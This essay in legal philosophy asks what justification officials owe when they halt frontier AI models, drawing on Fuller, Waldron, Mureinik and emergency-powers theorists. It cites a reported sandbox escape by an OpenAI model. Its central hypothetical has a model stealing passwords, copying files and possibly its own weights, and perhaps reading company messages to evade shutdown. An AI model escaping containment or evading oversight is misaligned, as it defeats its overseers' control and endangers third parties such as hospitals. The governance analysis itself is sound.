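# Rule-of-law duties of justification in governing frontier AI under uncertain catastrophic risk

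## What the rule of law requires and why frontier AI makes it hard to meet

The rule of law requires officials to use public power under general, public, prospective and clear rules, and through procedures that let people challenge its use. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the few companies that build them. Governments have begun to claim powers to restrict or stop these models because they might cause a catastrophe. Legal scholars and political philosophers have long asked how officials must justify coercion. The question is harder to answer for frontier AI because nobody can state in advance what the catastrophe would be or how probable it is.

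Suppose an official has the power to stop the release of a new model. Test results lead her to think the model may be dangerous, but she cannot put a defensible number on the danger. In an ordinary licensing dispute, she would owe the company a rule it could have read beforehand, a warning, a chance to reply, reasons and an appeal. Each of these is harder to provide in her case.

Governments differ in how far they already meet these demands. Just Security's *A Rule-of-Law Model for Governing AI Risks*, a 2026 commentary, sorts jurisdictions by whether the state controls AI through rules that are "public, prospective, and reviewable" or through discretion. It classes the European Union and Canada as rule-bound, though Canada's binding rules cover only the government's own use of AI. It places the United States at the discretionary end because its main tools are procurement and export controls,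 as in the June 2026 order against models of the AI company Anthropic. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that generally opposes regulation, similarly objects that the US executive can hold back a model without published criteria, a threshold or published reasons. Both are opinion pieces, but they show that some critics who want more AI regulation and some who want less share this concern.

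### Risk, deep uncertainty and unforeseen harm

A catastrophic risk is a chance of very large harm. Several laws and bills set the threshold at about 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from one incident. This threshold specifies how large the harm must be, but not how much anyone knows about it.

A regulator faces risk, in the strict sense, when she can list the possible outcomes and assign each a probability, as an insurer can for house fires. She faces deep uncertainty when there are no agreed probabilities and some of the possible harms cannot be listed. An unforeseen harm is one that nobody had listed before it happened.

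The definitions don't sort every case cleanly, because a harm can be foreseeable in kind but not in detail. In 2026, according to Just Security, an experimental OpenAI model escaped its sandbox (a sealed test environment) and hacked into a system at Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. A legislative drafter could have foreseen an escape from a test environment years earlier, but could hardly have named the victim or the route. How much this matters depends on how much detail a rule needs before it counts as law.

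### Fuller's eight requirements

The best-known account of what a rule needs comes from the American legal philosopher Lon Fuller, in *The Morality of Law*. He approached the subject through failure, under the heading "Eight Ways to Fail to Make Law". Turned round, the failures give eight requirements, here with invented examples from AI:

1. General: the rule covers every model that passes a stated capability test, and does not single out one company.
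2. Public: developers can read the threshold before they build a model that might cross it.
3. Prospective: a ban adopted in June does not turn a release in May into an offence.
4. Clear: the rule forbids "step-by-step help with making a nerve agent", where a worse rule would forbid "unacceptable danger".
5. Consistent: one agency does not order a company to publish test results that another agency has ordered it to keep secret.
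6. Possible to obey: the state does not order a company to recall every copy of a model that thousands of strangers have downloaded.
7. Stable: the threshold does not move each month with the newest release.
8. Applied as announced: an agency with a power over cyber risk does not use it to punish a model's politics.

Several of these provide notice, which means telling people beforehand what the rules require, or what measure officials are about to take against them and why. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Rule of Law* (2016) explains that notice matters for more than efficiency, because laws guide citizens as well as instructing officials how to respond when citizens disobey. A secret threshold for dangerous models could work perfectly well for officials, who would know exactly when to act, but the company would learn of the rule only when the order arrived. Fuller thought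 that judging people by unpublished or retrospective laws shows indifference to their "powers of self-determination". The economist Friedrich Hayek stressed the more practical problem that people cannot plan around power they cannot predict.

An order to stop one model can satisfy the first requirement, generality, even though it names a single company. Every legal system needs particular orders, and on the usual reading of generality, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes from the philosopher Joseph Raz, "open and relatively stable general rules" should guide them. A stop order meets the requirement if it applies a published threshold, but not if an official devises it for the occasion, even if she is right about the danger.

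Scholars disagree about how strictly to apply these requirements. In 1944, Hayek wanted all government action to follow rules "fixed and announced before-hand". Later scholars of administrative law called the hostility to official discretion in such theories "extravagant" and "absurd", since modern government cannot run without discretion. Fuller himself accepted that general rules do not suit every task of government and that some tasks call for something closer to management. One could argue that governing frontier AI is such a task because the rules would apply to few companies, the technology changes quickly, and regulators can talk to the companies every week. The argument seems sound for routine supervision, such as agreeing on a schedule of tests. It is much weaker for an order that takes a company's main product off the market, because people want rules to protect them from that kind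 of loss.

### Hearings and argument

The eight requirements mostly concern the form of rules and include little about how officials apply them to a particular case. In *The Rule of Law and the Importance of Procedure*, the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron regards this as a serious omission. He observes that when lawyers for the Guantanamo Bay detainees appealed to the rule of law, they wanted a hearing.

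He therefore adds ten procedural requirements to Fuller's eight principles. Government should impose no "penalty, stigma, or serious loss" on anyone except through a hearing before an impartial tribunal and a legally trained, independent judge. The person affected should have a lawyer and time to prepare, be present at every critical stage, confront opposing witnesses, present evidence, and argue about what the law means. There should be some assurance that the government gathered its evidence under proper supervision. The tribunal should give reasons that respond to the parties' arguments, and there should be some right of appeal. A company that has to withdraw a frontier model suffers a serious loss, so the whole list applies unless something overrides it.

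Waldron defends the list by appeal to dignity. Applying a norm to a person, he writes, is not like deciding what to do about "a rabid animal or a dilapidated house", because a person has a point of view and can explain herself. This argument applies imperfectly to AI, where the official is dealing with a corporation about a machine. An official who stops an unsafe model is rather like a building inspector who condemns an unsafe house. But the owner of the house can still contest the inspector's findings, and a developer has more to contribute than most owners because it usually knows its model better than the regulator does. A hearing gives the official a good chance to discover that she has misread a test. For frontier AI, this argument from accuracy is probably stronger than the argument from dignity.

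Waldron admits that hearings make the law less predictable, even when there is plenty of time for them. If a company may argue that "severe risk" does not cover its model, it gets a say in how the law applies to it, but every other developer becomes a little less sure what the term means. He thinks this tension between argument and predictability is largely unavoidable, and that the rule of law calls for both.

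### From procedure to justification

An official could follow a clear published rule, hold a full hearing and still have no good reason for her order. The South African lawyer Etienne Mureinik addressed this problem in a 1994 article on his country's interim constitution. He argued that the constitution should lead from apartheid's culture of authority to a culture of justification, "in which every exercise of power is expected to be justified". Klaaren (2014), in *Human Rights & South African Constitutionalism*, quotes Mureinik's view that government should lead by the cogency of its case and "not the fear inspired by the force at its command".

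*Justifying the culture of justification* shows how radical this duty is. It covers every act that affects a person, whereas a more conventional view would cover only limits on a few fundamental rights. The reasons must also be good in substance, so a proper legislative vote is not enough. On this reading, the courts are mainly responsible for enforcing the duty. Klaaren thinks a purely judicial reading misreads Mureinik, who meant Parliament and independent institutions to justify themselves too. The wider reading matters for AI because an agency that waits for a court to ask for its reasons may have stopped a model for months before giving any.

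Mureinik expected governments to justify their decisions, but not to prove them right. Writing about social rights, he imagined a government that builds a nuclear submarine before it has delivered the education that the constitution promised, and defends this by arguing that the economic benefits will reach the poor. According to Klaaren, Mureinik thought the government should make that case in court, where others can attack it, and the court should uphold the programme if the case is plausible. Applied to AI, this suggests that the official must put forward a case that can survive informed criticism, but need not show that a catastrophe will happen.

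Courts in many countries test such a case for proportionality, in four steps that *Justifying the culture of justification* sets out. First, the measure must have a legitimate goal, such as preventing mass casualties but not favouring a rival company. Second, it must help achieve that goal, which is doubtful if an equally capable model stays on sale elsewhere. Third, it must be necessary, meaning that no milder measure, such as limiting access to vetted users, would work equally well. Finally, the court weighs the burden on the company and its users against the importance of the goal. The legal scholars Moshe Cohen-Eliya and Iddo Porat see this test spreading around the world, but they classify the United States as a culture of authority. If they are right, Mureinik's standard has the weakest support in the country whose companies lead frontier AI development.

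The word "justify" tends to blur two requirements. Public justification is the moral demand that coercion rest on reasons that the people subject to it could reasonably accept. The duty to give reasons is the legal requirement that an official state the facts, legal basis and reasoning behind her decision. An official can satisfy either without the other. She might publish detailed reasons that rest on a premise no reasonable developer could accept, or she might have an excellent case and publish none of it.

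Whether a democratic vote can meet the moral demand for justification is disputed. The legal theorist Dimitrios Kyritsis has pointed out that a right to justification does not settle what kind of justification people are owed, and a fair vote might be enough. *Justifying the culture of justification* replies that where people reasonably disagree, respecting each person as someone entitled to reasons requires a substantive justification as well as a fair vote. Informed people disagree sharply about catastrophic risk from AI, so on this view an official must still defend each shutdown on its merits, even when a statute authorises it.

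Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, adds the sociological point that people can fail to accept power even when it is used for good ends. He is writing about the power AI systems exercise over people, but the point applies equally to a state's orders to developers, since a shutdown that prevents a disaster will look arbitrary to people who never learn what it prevented.

### Who is owed reasons

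The official has four audiences, and they need different things from her.

The recipient of an order, normally the developer, needs enough detail to comply with it and to object to it. "Your model is too dangerous" doesn't give enough detail for either. A useful statement of reasons identifies the capability, the test that revealed it, and the change that would lead the regulator to lift the order.

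The public includes the people whom the order protects, the customers who lose a service and the rival firms that want to know whether they will face a similar order. Few of them can assess a technical evaluation. Abiri suggests substitutes for cases where a full explanation is not feasible, including stable published principles and short letters of reasons in plain language. These would also suit a regulator, provided the letters include facts specific to the case.

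Courts need a record to check the decision against. A company that receives no published reasons can still sue, since Just Security lists litigation after the fact as the recourse available in the United States. The Cato Institute therefore goes too far in claiming that such a company "has no way to turn to the courts". But the company has to guess at the reasons it must rebut, and the judge has little to review.

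The legislature needs to know how officials are using the power it gave them, so that it can decide whether to narrow, extend or repeal that power. It can learn little from a single order, so it needs to see the pattern across cases, including those in which officials considered acting but did not.

### Where frontier AI strains these duties

The requirements that law be clear and prospective are hard to meet when nobody can name the harms beforehand. A statute that lists forbidden capabilities will miss any that nobody thought of. Lawmakers can cover those by forbidding "unacceptable risk", but developers will then have almost no guidance about what to avoid.

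The right to a hearing is hard to honor when officials must act quickly. Once a developer releases a model's weights (the file of numbers that makes it work), other people can copy them, and no later order can recover the copies. An official who fears this may want to issue an emergency order, which takes effect before its recipient has had a hearing. The danger is less urgent when a model runs only on the company's own servers, because the company can switch it off as easily next week as today, although the model may do harm in the meantime.

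Officials have difficulty meeting the requirement of publicity and the duty to give reasons when their evidence is dangerous to publish. A precise account of how a model breaks into a power grid's control system also serves as instructions for doing it. Abiri distinguishes two reasons that even evidence that is safe to publish may be hard to disclose. Developers guard the details as trade secrets, and the systems are so complex that experts often cannot explain them. In the second case, an official who hides nothing may know what the model did in a test but have no idea why it did it.

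Each of these difficulties would be manageable on its own, because legal systems commonly let one safeguard make up for the weakness of another. A company can tolerably be held to a vague rule if it can argue about the rule's meaning before the order takes effect. Seizure without a hearing is acceptable when the rule is exact, as when a food inspector removes meat with a bacterial count above a published limit. Frontier AI can weaken both safeguards in the same case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that it is difficult to make a case at a hearing when the governing law is secret or indeterminate. A later hearing is therefore a weaker remedy if the rule was vague and the evidence stays closed.

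Just Security draws the opposite conclusion from high stakes. It argues that companies and governments racing to build more powerful AI have reason to discount safety, so only binding rules set in advance will restrain them, and they will not restrain themselves when it matters most if they are left to their own discretion. This account of the temptation is persuasive, but it assumes that someone can write the rules, which is uncertain for harms that nobody can list. Theorists of emergency, from Carl Schmitt to David Dyzenhaus, have a deeper disagreement about whether legal duties survive an emergency at all.

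### The duties

Together, Fuller's account of rules, Waldron's of procedure and Mureinik's of justification impose eight duties on the official, listed below in roughly the order she would meet them. Two of these, setting an end date and giving a later account, are on neither Fuller's list nor Waldron's. They follow from Mureinik's principle that every exercise of power must be justified, because keeping an order in force is as much an exercise of power as issuing it and so needs its own justification.

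| Duty | What the official must do | Audience that most needs it | Main source of strain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | Point to a general rule, already in force, that permits the measure | Courts, legislature | Harms that nobody could name when the rule was written |
| Notice | Tell developers what the rules require, and warn the addressee before acting | Addressee | Unforeseen harms; lack of time |
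| Stated reasons | Set out the facts, the legal basis and the reasoning | All four | Evidence that is dangerous to publish |
| Evidence | Show what supports the belief that the model is dangerous | Addressee, courts | Deep uncertainty; secrecy |
| Proportion | Explain why no milder measure would deal with the danger | Addressee, courts | Deep uncertainty about what a milder measure would prevent |
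| Review | Let an independent body hear the addressee and overturn the order | Addressee, courts | Lack of time; secrecy |
| End date | Fix a day on which the measure lapses unless she justifies it again | Addressee, legislature | A danger that nobody can show to be over |
| Later account | Report afterwards what she did, why, and whether she was right | Public, legislature | Secrecy; no way to observe a catastrophe that did not happen |

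## Whether an emergency suspends the duty to justify

Suppose that engineers at an AI company find that a model they are testing has obtained passwords for computers outside the company and is copying files to them. They can't tell whether the files include the model's own weights. They call the agency that supervises frontier AI and warn that, if the model is copying itself, it will finish in about six hours. The official on duty wants to order the company to switch the model off. She also wants two cloud providers to disconnect the machines it has reached, some of which run a hospital's booking system. Her statute lets her stop a model only after ten days' notice and a hearing, with no exception for emergencies.

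Saying that the ordinary rules don't apply in an emergency could mean three things. The emergency might suspend a duty, so that an official never has to perform it. It might postpone the duty, so that she acts now and performs it later. Or it might change the form of the duty, so that she performs it at once but in a quicker way, such as by telephoning the company instead of giving it ten days' notice. Theorists of emergency government disagree mainly about which of these an emergency can do, and to which duties.

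### Schmitt and the exception

Carl Schmitt, a German jurist who worked in the Weimar Republic and later supported the Nazi regime, held that an emergency can suspend legal duties altogether. In *Political Theology* (1922), he argued that every legal norm presupposes a normal situation. The ten-day rule in the official's statute, for example, presupposes that the company will still control the model ten days later. When the normal situation collapses, the norm no longer applies, because "there exists no norm that is applicable to chaos" (Schmitt, quoted in Oren Gross's *Chaos and Rules*, 2003). Nobody can list the extreme cases in advance, so no rule can identify one or prescribe the response. Someone has to decide, and for Schmitt that person is the sovereign. If he is right, the official (or more likely the head of government above her) may do whatever she thinks best. She owes no reasons,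 tonight or later, because there is no standard for testing them.

Some liberal philosophers have conceded part of this. Gross cites Charles Fried, who defended absolute rights but thought it "fanatical" to insist on them where killing one innocent person might save a whole nation. Fried held that the usual categories of right and wrong stop applying in such a case. Frederick Schauer objected that this leaves a theorist with nothing to say about harms that are very large but fall short of catastrophe in Fried's sense. The objection matters for AI because a disaster at the usual legal threshold of about 50 deaths would be terrible but would not threaten a nation's existence, so an official who wants to prevent one can't simply rely on an argument about national survival.

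Schmitt also moves too quickly from the claim that nobody can describe an emergency in advance to the claim that no rule can govern it. A rule can settle who decides, for how long and under whose supervision, without specifying the emergency. The Roman Republic had such rules. In a crisis the Senate could propose that the two consuls appoint a dictator, but no consul could appoint himself, and the dictator's term could not exceed six months. In *The Emergency Constitution*, the constitutional theorist Bruce Ackerman (2004) counts about ninety dictators in three hundred years and finds that none broke the time limit. A defender of Schmitt could reply that the limit held only because the dictators chose to respect it, and that a man with an army could have ignored it. That is true, but a powerful enough person can break any rule, and it doesn't follow that he has no duty to keep it.

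Schmitt's career shows how far emergency powers can spread. According to Scheuerman (2000), he was a prominent adviser to the German governments of 1930 to 1933, which used the Weimar Constitution's emergency clauses for far-reaching economic and social regulation. An agency allowed to disregard the law when a model is escaping could likewise come to treat every problem in the AI industry as an emergency. Gross rejects Schmitt's theory as an account of what officials should do, but grants that it describes some of what they do.

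### Locke and Gross on breaking the law openly

John Locke gave the executive a power he called prerogative, "nothing but the Power of doing publick good without a Rule". He thought that legislatures could not foresee everything and might act too slowly, so the executive had to be free to act without the law and sometimes against it. Unlike Schmitt, Locke applied a standard to this power, since a ruler who used it for anything except the public good was a tyrant. But he assumed that the people had tacitly consented in advance to its proper use, and he gave the ruler the benefit of the doubt. If the people thought a ruler had abused the power, they could only revolt. On this view, the official may order the shutdown if it serves the public good, and she need not explain it to anyone afterwards. Revolution is an unlikely remedy for a software company, so in practice Locke, like Schmitt, suspends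 her duty to give reasons.

Gross keeps Locke's power but replaces the tacit consent with an explicit account to the public. He proposes to leave the law as it is and let officials break it openly in an emergency, because he is dissatisfied with two more familiar positions. If the law makes no allowance for emergencies, officials will break it anyway when disaster looms, and then deny it. If judges and legislators stretch the law to fit the emergency, the stretched version remains after the crisis and courts begin to apply it to ordinary cases.

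Under this procedure, the official first acts outside the law, at her own risk. She then tells the public what she did and why, and admits that it was unlawful. Finally, the public accepts or rejects her conduct, either directly or through the legislature. To accept it, the legislature might pass an act of indemnity, which protects her from lawsuits, or voters might re-elect the leader who gave the order. If the public rejects her conduct, or never decides, she may have to resign, pay damages or face prosecution. The people she harmed may be entitled to compensation even if the public approves.

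Gross illustrates the procedure with the case of George Little, an American naval captain. During hostilities with France around 1800, Congress authorized the navy to seize ships sailing to French ports. President John Adams told his captains to seize ships sailing from French ports as well, and Little captured a Danish-flagged merchant ship coming from one. In 1804 the Supreme Court made him pay damages, despite his orders and his good motives, because the president could not authorize what Congress had not. Congress later reimbursed him, so upholding the law did not ruin a man who had acted for his country's good.

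Officials can't count on such treatment. General Andrew Jackson defied a writ of habeas corpus in New Orleans and imprisoned the judge who issued it. He was fined $1,000, and Congress took 29 years to repay him. Gross welcomes this uncertainty because it makes officials hesitate before they break the law.

In the six-hour case, the official would issue her order even though the statute forbids it. The next day she would announce that she had broken the law and ask the legislature for indemnity, while the company and the hospital remained free to sue her. Gross therefore postpones the duty to give reasons but makes it more demanding. She must show that the shutdown was useful and explain why it was worth violating a principle the community values. He expects her to act with more restraint that night because she knows she will have to give this explanation.

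Ackerman objects that "lawlessness, once publicly embraced, may escalate uncontrollably". After an attack, officials who have made a virtue of breaking the law might stir up more fear to keep doing it. An official willing to break the law also may not be candid about it. Thomas Jefferson, whom Gross takes as a model, believed that the Louisiana Purchase went beyond the Constitution, but he admitted this in a private letter.

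Gross replies that officials in a country with an old and respected constitution will be uneasy about breaking it, and that no theory of emergency powers can save a people who have stopped caring about liberty. This reply makes the procedure depend heavily on the official's personal risk, which may be small. Gross notes that the US government almost always pays when its officials lose lawsuits over constitutional violations. An agency official who acts with her government's support would probably be just as well protected.

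### Deference and the holes in administrative law

The American law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule think that judges and legislators should mostly defer to the executive in an emergency. The executive can act quickly and keep secrets, and it usually knows more than a court, so a judge who second-guesses it is likely to make things worse. They regard politics as the main check on abuse, since leaders have to face voters and opponents. On their view, if the company urgently asks a judge to block the order, the judge should refuse, and any later court review should be light. The official owes the courts little justification, though her superiors still have to persuade the public.

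Vermeule's *Our Schmittian Administrative Law* (2009) adds that American law already largely works this way. It contains "black holes", where a statute or an established practice explicitly exempts the executive from legal constraint, and "grey holes", where a constraint formally exists but courts apply it so loosely that it barely limits the executive. For example, an agency must normally publish a proposed rule and invite comments, but it can skip this step if it has "good cause". If courts accept almost any cause during a crisis, the exemption becomes a grey hole. Vermeule thinks such holes are inevitable and calls the hope of eliminating them "utopian".

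It is unclear how often courts behave like this. Epstein (2023) treats Vermeule's account of the lower courts after September 11, 2001 as a hypothesis that still needs empirical testing. A commentary in Law & Liberty looked briefly at the use of the good-cause exemption and found a pattern "quite at odds" with a Schmittian emergency state, though its author declined to call this research. Vermeule may well be right that the exemptions exist but wrong about how much courts relax their scrutiny in a crisis.

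Even if he is right on both points, officials may still owe reasons. A judge who defers to an official's judgment has to know what that judgment was. If the official gave no reasons, the judge can defer only to the fact that the official acted. Deference can therefore make review less strict without removing the duty to give reasons. Grey holes also arguably do more damage than black ones, because they give an arbitrary order a judge's approval, whereas in a black hole everyone can see that no law constrains the official.

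Another weakness of political checks is that voters can't punish an abuse they never hear about. Posner and Vermeule reply that leaders need public trust and can earn it by constraining themselves, such as by bringing political opponents into their decisions. Presidents have reason to do this when they need support for a war. An agency that takes one AI model offline needs much less support, and it may prefer to say nothing.

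### Ackerman's rising majorities

Ackerman would put emergency powers inside the law and have the legislature limit how long they last. He is writing about terrorism after September 11, which he doesn't think threatens the survival of Western democracies. In his view, emergency powers are meant to reassure a frightened public and prevent a second attack without permanently damaging civil liberties. He doubts that written limits are enough, because a president can always find clever lawyers to stretch them. He therefore relies on repeated votes to extend the powers, which become harder to win over time.

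| Period | What keeps the emergency in force |
|---|---|
| First week, or at most two if the legislature is not sitting | The executive's declaration |
| Next two or three months | A simple majority of the legislature |
| Next two months | 60 percent |
| Next two months | 70 percent |
| Every later two-month period | 80 percent |

Under Ackerman's scheme, 21 members of a 100-seat legislature could end the emergency after six or seven months. A governing party would find it hard to prolong one for electoral advantage, since it would need more and more of its opponents' votes. Ackerman also expects the executive to use its powers more gently if it knows it will need those votes. South Africa's constitution has a simpler version, with a 60 percent requirement for later renewals.

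The scheme would fail if the government could hide what it was doing, so the opposition would have a majority on the committees that oversee the emergency. The opposition would nominate three candidates for each chair, and the governing party would choose one. The executive would have to give the committees all its documents immediately. The committees would report to the legislature before each vote, in secret session if necessary, and decide how much to publish. When the emergency ended, an inquiry led by the opposition would publish a report within a year.

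Ackerman's rules delay justification only briefly, because the executive has to defend itself within a week or two. They make a larger change to who receives the justification. Elected opponents receive it every two months, but innocent detainees receive less justification than the criminal law would normally give them. Ackerman wants the government to compensate these detainees, and he gives judges a supporting role.

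Other scholars distrust any plan for a special emergency regime. Tribe and Gudridge (2004), in *The Anti-Emergency Constitution*, begin their reply by complaining of a "season for talk of leaving the Constitution behind". One reason for distrust is that a government with emergency powers may look for emergencies. Ackerman guards against this by requiring an actual attack before anyone can declare an emergency. He rejects "clear and present danger" as a trigger because security services always have alarming reports, usually secret, that a politician can cite.

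This trigger works badly in the six-hour case because the model hasn't hurt anyone yet, so the official would have no emergency powers. A legislature could make the escape the trigger, but the official would then be relying on ambiguous evidence that outsiders can't easily check, which is what Ackerman wanted to avoid. His reason for requiring an attack before granting emergency powers is also specific to terrorism, since he wants to calm the public after a first strike and an AI regulator needs to prevent one.

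### Legality during the emergency

David Dyzenhaus argues in *The Constitution of Law* that officials remain bound by law in an emergency. Drawing mainly on British, Australian and Canadian cases, he argues that law provides a "moral resource" for governments under great stress. Judges play an important part in maintaining the rule of law, but the legislature and the executive must also help maintain it. The official therefore has the same duties even when no judge is available to enforce them. At two in the morning, she still has to find a legal basis for her order, listen to the company by telephone and write down her reasons.

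This may seem to demand either too much of her or too little. She can't hold a proper hearing in six hours, but if a telephone call counts as a hearing, legality might come to require only what she had time for. Gross would add that once the law accepts a telephone call as a hearing, agencies will want to use calls in ordinary cases too.

A defender of Dyzenhaus can answer that the legislature should have prepared for this. It could have put a judge on call, required a one-page statement of reasons with every emergency order, and guaranteed the company a full hearing within days. The hearing would then take a different form only in emergencies, under rules the legislature had chosen calmly. This is a good answer for most cases, but it doesn't help an official whose legislature did nothing. She would have to ask the company to shut the model down voluntarily, or ask a court for an injunction.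 If both refused, Dyzenhaus's position would require her to let the six hours run out, and this is where it is least attractive.

Criddle and Fox-Decent (2012), in *Human Rights, Emergencies, and the Rule of Law*, reach a similar conclusion from the idea that a state is a fiduciary, someone who holds power on behalf of others and must use it for them. A state that assumes sovereign power takes on a duty to guarantee the "secure and equal freedom" of everyone subject to it. They argue that emergency powers come from the same relationship and carry the same duty, and that this answers Schmitt. Fox-Decent and Criddle (2018) later connect the theory with Fuller's account of law.

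In an earlier draft, Criddle and Fox-Decent conclude from this that once a state has declared an emergency, the theory favors "more robust public notification, justification, and contestation". On this view, an emergency increases the duty to justify. This makes sense for fiduciaries in general, because beneficiaries have more reason to ask what a trustee is doing when she gains wider powers and they lose some of their usual controls over her.

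The official is a fiduciary for people whose interests conflict. The company wants its model back, the hospital wants its booking system, and everyone else wants protection from a danger that may not exist. Ordinary trustees whose beneficiaries have conflicting interests must treat them fairly and account to each of them. The official could do the same by explaining to the hospital why its loss was necessary. It is less certain that the company is a beneficiary. The draft extends the state's duty to every person subject to its power, citizen or not, but the groups it includes are those that human rights law protects. A corporation may have to base its claim to reasons on ordinary administrative law.

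### How frontier AI differs from the classic emergency

Most of these theorists limited their claims to particular kinds of emergency. Gross addresses violent crises such as rebellions, wars and terrorism, and leaves aside economic crises and natural disasters. The blog post *From executive to administration* (2008) notes that Vermeule also set these aside, though he took some examples from environmental rules. It suggests there may be good reasons to distinguish between types of emergency. Ackerman wants separate rules for different emergencies and praises Canada for having them. Its Emergencies Act requires renewal every 30 days for a threat to public order and every 120 days for a war. A model that escapes its developer's control fits none of the usual types well.

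A model could copy itself to another computer weeks before anyone noticed, or appear to have done so when it hadn't, whereas everyone knew about the attacks of September 11 as they happened. This is a serious problem for Gross, because under his procedure the public judges whether the official was right to break the law. If the official's order prevents a disaster, the public sees the same outcome as it would if the danger had been imaginary. In Captain Little's case, by contrast, the Court could establish which way the ship had been sailing. Unless the official preserves the logs and lets independent engineers examine them, the public will probably judge her by how popular she is.

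An emergency over a stolen AI model has no clear end. A war between states usually ends with a surrender or a treaty, but a stolen copy of a model can sit on a hard drive indefinitely, and nobody can prove that the last copy is gone. If an official is allowed to give her reasons "once the emergency is over", she may never have to give them. In AI cases, postponement is defensible only if her reasons are due on a fixed date.

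Ackerman's rule that each renewal needs a larger legislative majority would give emergency orders expiry dates, but it could also end an order while the danger remains unresolved. If experts still disagree after six months about whether a copy of the model has survived, the government is unlikely to win the required 80 percent of the legislature, and the order will lapse. The rule is better suited to the agency's general power to act without hearings. The legislature could let that power expire while the order against this one model continued under ordinary procedures, since there would have been ample time by then to hold a hearing.

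**Private control.** Classic theories of emergency power assume that the state commands the soldiers and spies. Here the developer discovered the problem, decided whether to call the agency, holds the evidence, and can switch the model off. Schmitt defines the sovereign as whoever decides that an exception exists, and for the first hour or so that is the developer. Private control also weakens the case for deference to the executive, which rests partly on the executive's superior information. The agency still has good reason not to defer to the developer, despite the developer's better information, because the developer has a commercial interest in the model.

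The official may not need an order, because the company controls the model and many companies would switch it off if she telephoned and asked. This would be quick and legal, but it would leave no order to challenge and perhaps no record of the request. A company that depends on the agency's goodwill might not feel free to refuse, and rivals and customers would never learn why the service had stopped. None of the theories covers such informal pressure in detail, though it may be how most six-hour cases end. The agency should at least have to record each request and the reasons for it.

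Private control makes quick action easier to defend in one respect. Ackerman worries most about measures against suspected enemies, such as mass detention. He worries less about disaster laws that let officials seize property or impose a quarantine, because the people affected are merely unlucky and the government has no reason to treat them harshly. An order to switch off a model costs a company money but puts nobody in prison, so it looks more like disaster relief. The comparison is less reassuring if the government has quarreled with the company or favors one of its competitors.

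Legislatures can foresee that a model might escape, even if they can't predict the details, so they can write a general emergency clause that sets out who may act, for how long and subject to what review. Locke and Schmitt both rely on the claim that legislatures can't foresee emergencies, which doesn't hold for this kind. If a government had years to write an emergency clause and didn't, the lack of a rule is a weak excuse. Gross's procedure, if it has a place in AI governance, should be reserved for dangers that even a general clause would miss. Otherwise, legislatures could neglect the problem and leave officials to break the law on their behalf.

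### What six hours can change

Some of the eight duties take longer than others. The official can telephone the company in five minutes and write three sentences of reasons in ten, but she can't arrange a fair hearing before eight o'clock. Schmitt would release her from all eight duties. Locke would ask only that she act for the public good, and Posner and Vermeule would make her superiors answerable mainly through politics. The other theories support relaxing some of the duties and keeping others.

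| Duty | Effect of the deadline | What the official should do | Closest support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | Remains | Rely on an emergency clause; if there is none, seek consent or an injunction. An open breach is the last resort | Dyzenhaus; Gross for the breach |
| Notice | Changes form | Telephone the company and the cloud providers before the order takes effect | Dyzenhaus |
| Stated reasons | Changes form; partly postponed | Give a short statement with the order and a full one by a fixed date | Criddle and Fox-Decent; Gross for the later statement |
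| Evidence | Changes form | Record what the engineers reported and have the company preserve its logs | Dyzenhaus |
| Proportion | Remains | Ask whether cutting the model's internet connection would be enough | Dyzenhaus |
| Review | Postponed | Give the company a hearing within days | Dyzenhaus |
| End date | Remains | Write an expiry date into the order | Ackerman |
| Later account | Remains, and becomes more demanding | Report publicly on whether the danger was real | Gross; Ackerman |

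The duty to give notice is the one most likely to need true suspension. If the model can read the company's email or listen to its calls, a warning to the company might also warn the model, which could then copy itself faster or hide. The official would have good reason to go straight to the cloud providers and tell the company nothing until the providers had disconnected the machines. This exception lasts only as long as a warning could defeat the order, which might be a few minutes, and then she should notify the company at once.

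## Whether a disputed catastrophic risk can justify coercion

In the six-hour case, engineers told the official they could see a model copying files. Usually she'll have less evidence. Suppose a company plans to release a new model on Monday, and her advisers fear it could cause a $100 billion disaster. One adviser puts the chance at 10 percent and another at 0.01 percent, and neither can show that the other is wrong. Halting the release for 30 days would cost the company and its customers about $1 billion. The company asks why it should bear that cost for a danger that many well-informed people consider negligible.

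### The objection from reasonable disagreement

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think officials have no good justification for coercion when the feared disaster is human extinction. Their 2024 essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in their newsletter, now called AI as Normal Technology, starts from the principle of public justification, which holds that a liberal state shouldn't limit people's freedom because of "controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject". Someone who predicts the odds in a horse race needn't defend them, because nobody has to take them seriously. But an official who acts on a forecast has to explain it to the people who will bear the burdens of her decision, and she can't do that unless the forecaster has explained it to her.

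Forecasters usually explain a probability by counting similar cases, as insurers do. Nobody can do this for extinction caused by AI, and Narayanan and Kapoor think that substitutes such as animal extinctions are no guide to whether people will lose control of a superintelligent machine. Forecasters can also reason from a reliable theory. Astronomers can estimate how often huge asteroids strike because they have recorded thousands of small impacts and understand the physics, but there is no comparable theory for AI. Forecasters must therefore rely on personal judgment, which varies widely. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 percent. The median superforecaster, someone with an excellent record of predicting other events, put it at 0.38 percent, although the two groups had spent months trying to persuade each other.

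A good track record at predicting elections is little reason to trust someone's estimate of extinction risk. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event. One always reports it. The other does too, except that she reports anything below 1 percent as 1 percent, so she overstates a one-in-a-million danger by a factor of ten thousand. Showing with 95 percent confidence that the first forecaster is better would take about a hundred million forecasts under one standard scoring rule and about a trillion under another.

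They put the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict freedom, so they look hard for reasons forecasters might exaggerate the danger and set aside reasons forecasters might understate it. They conclude that governments should not restrict AI development based on these estimates, and should prefer policies that help even if the risk is negligible.

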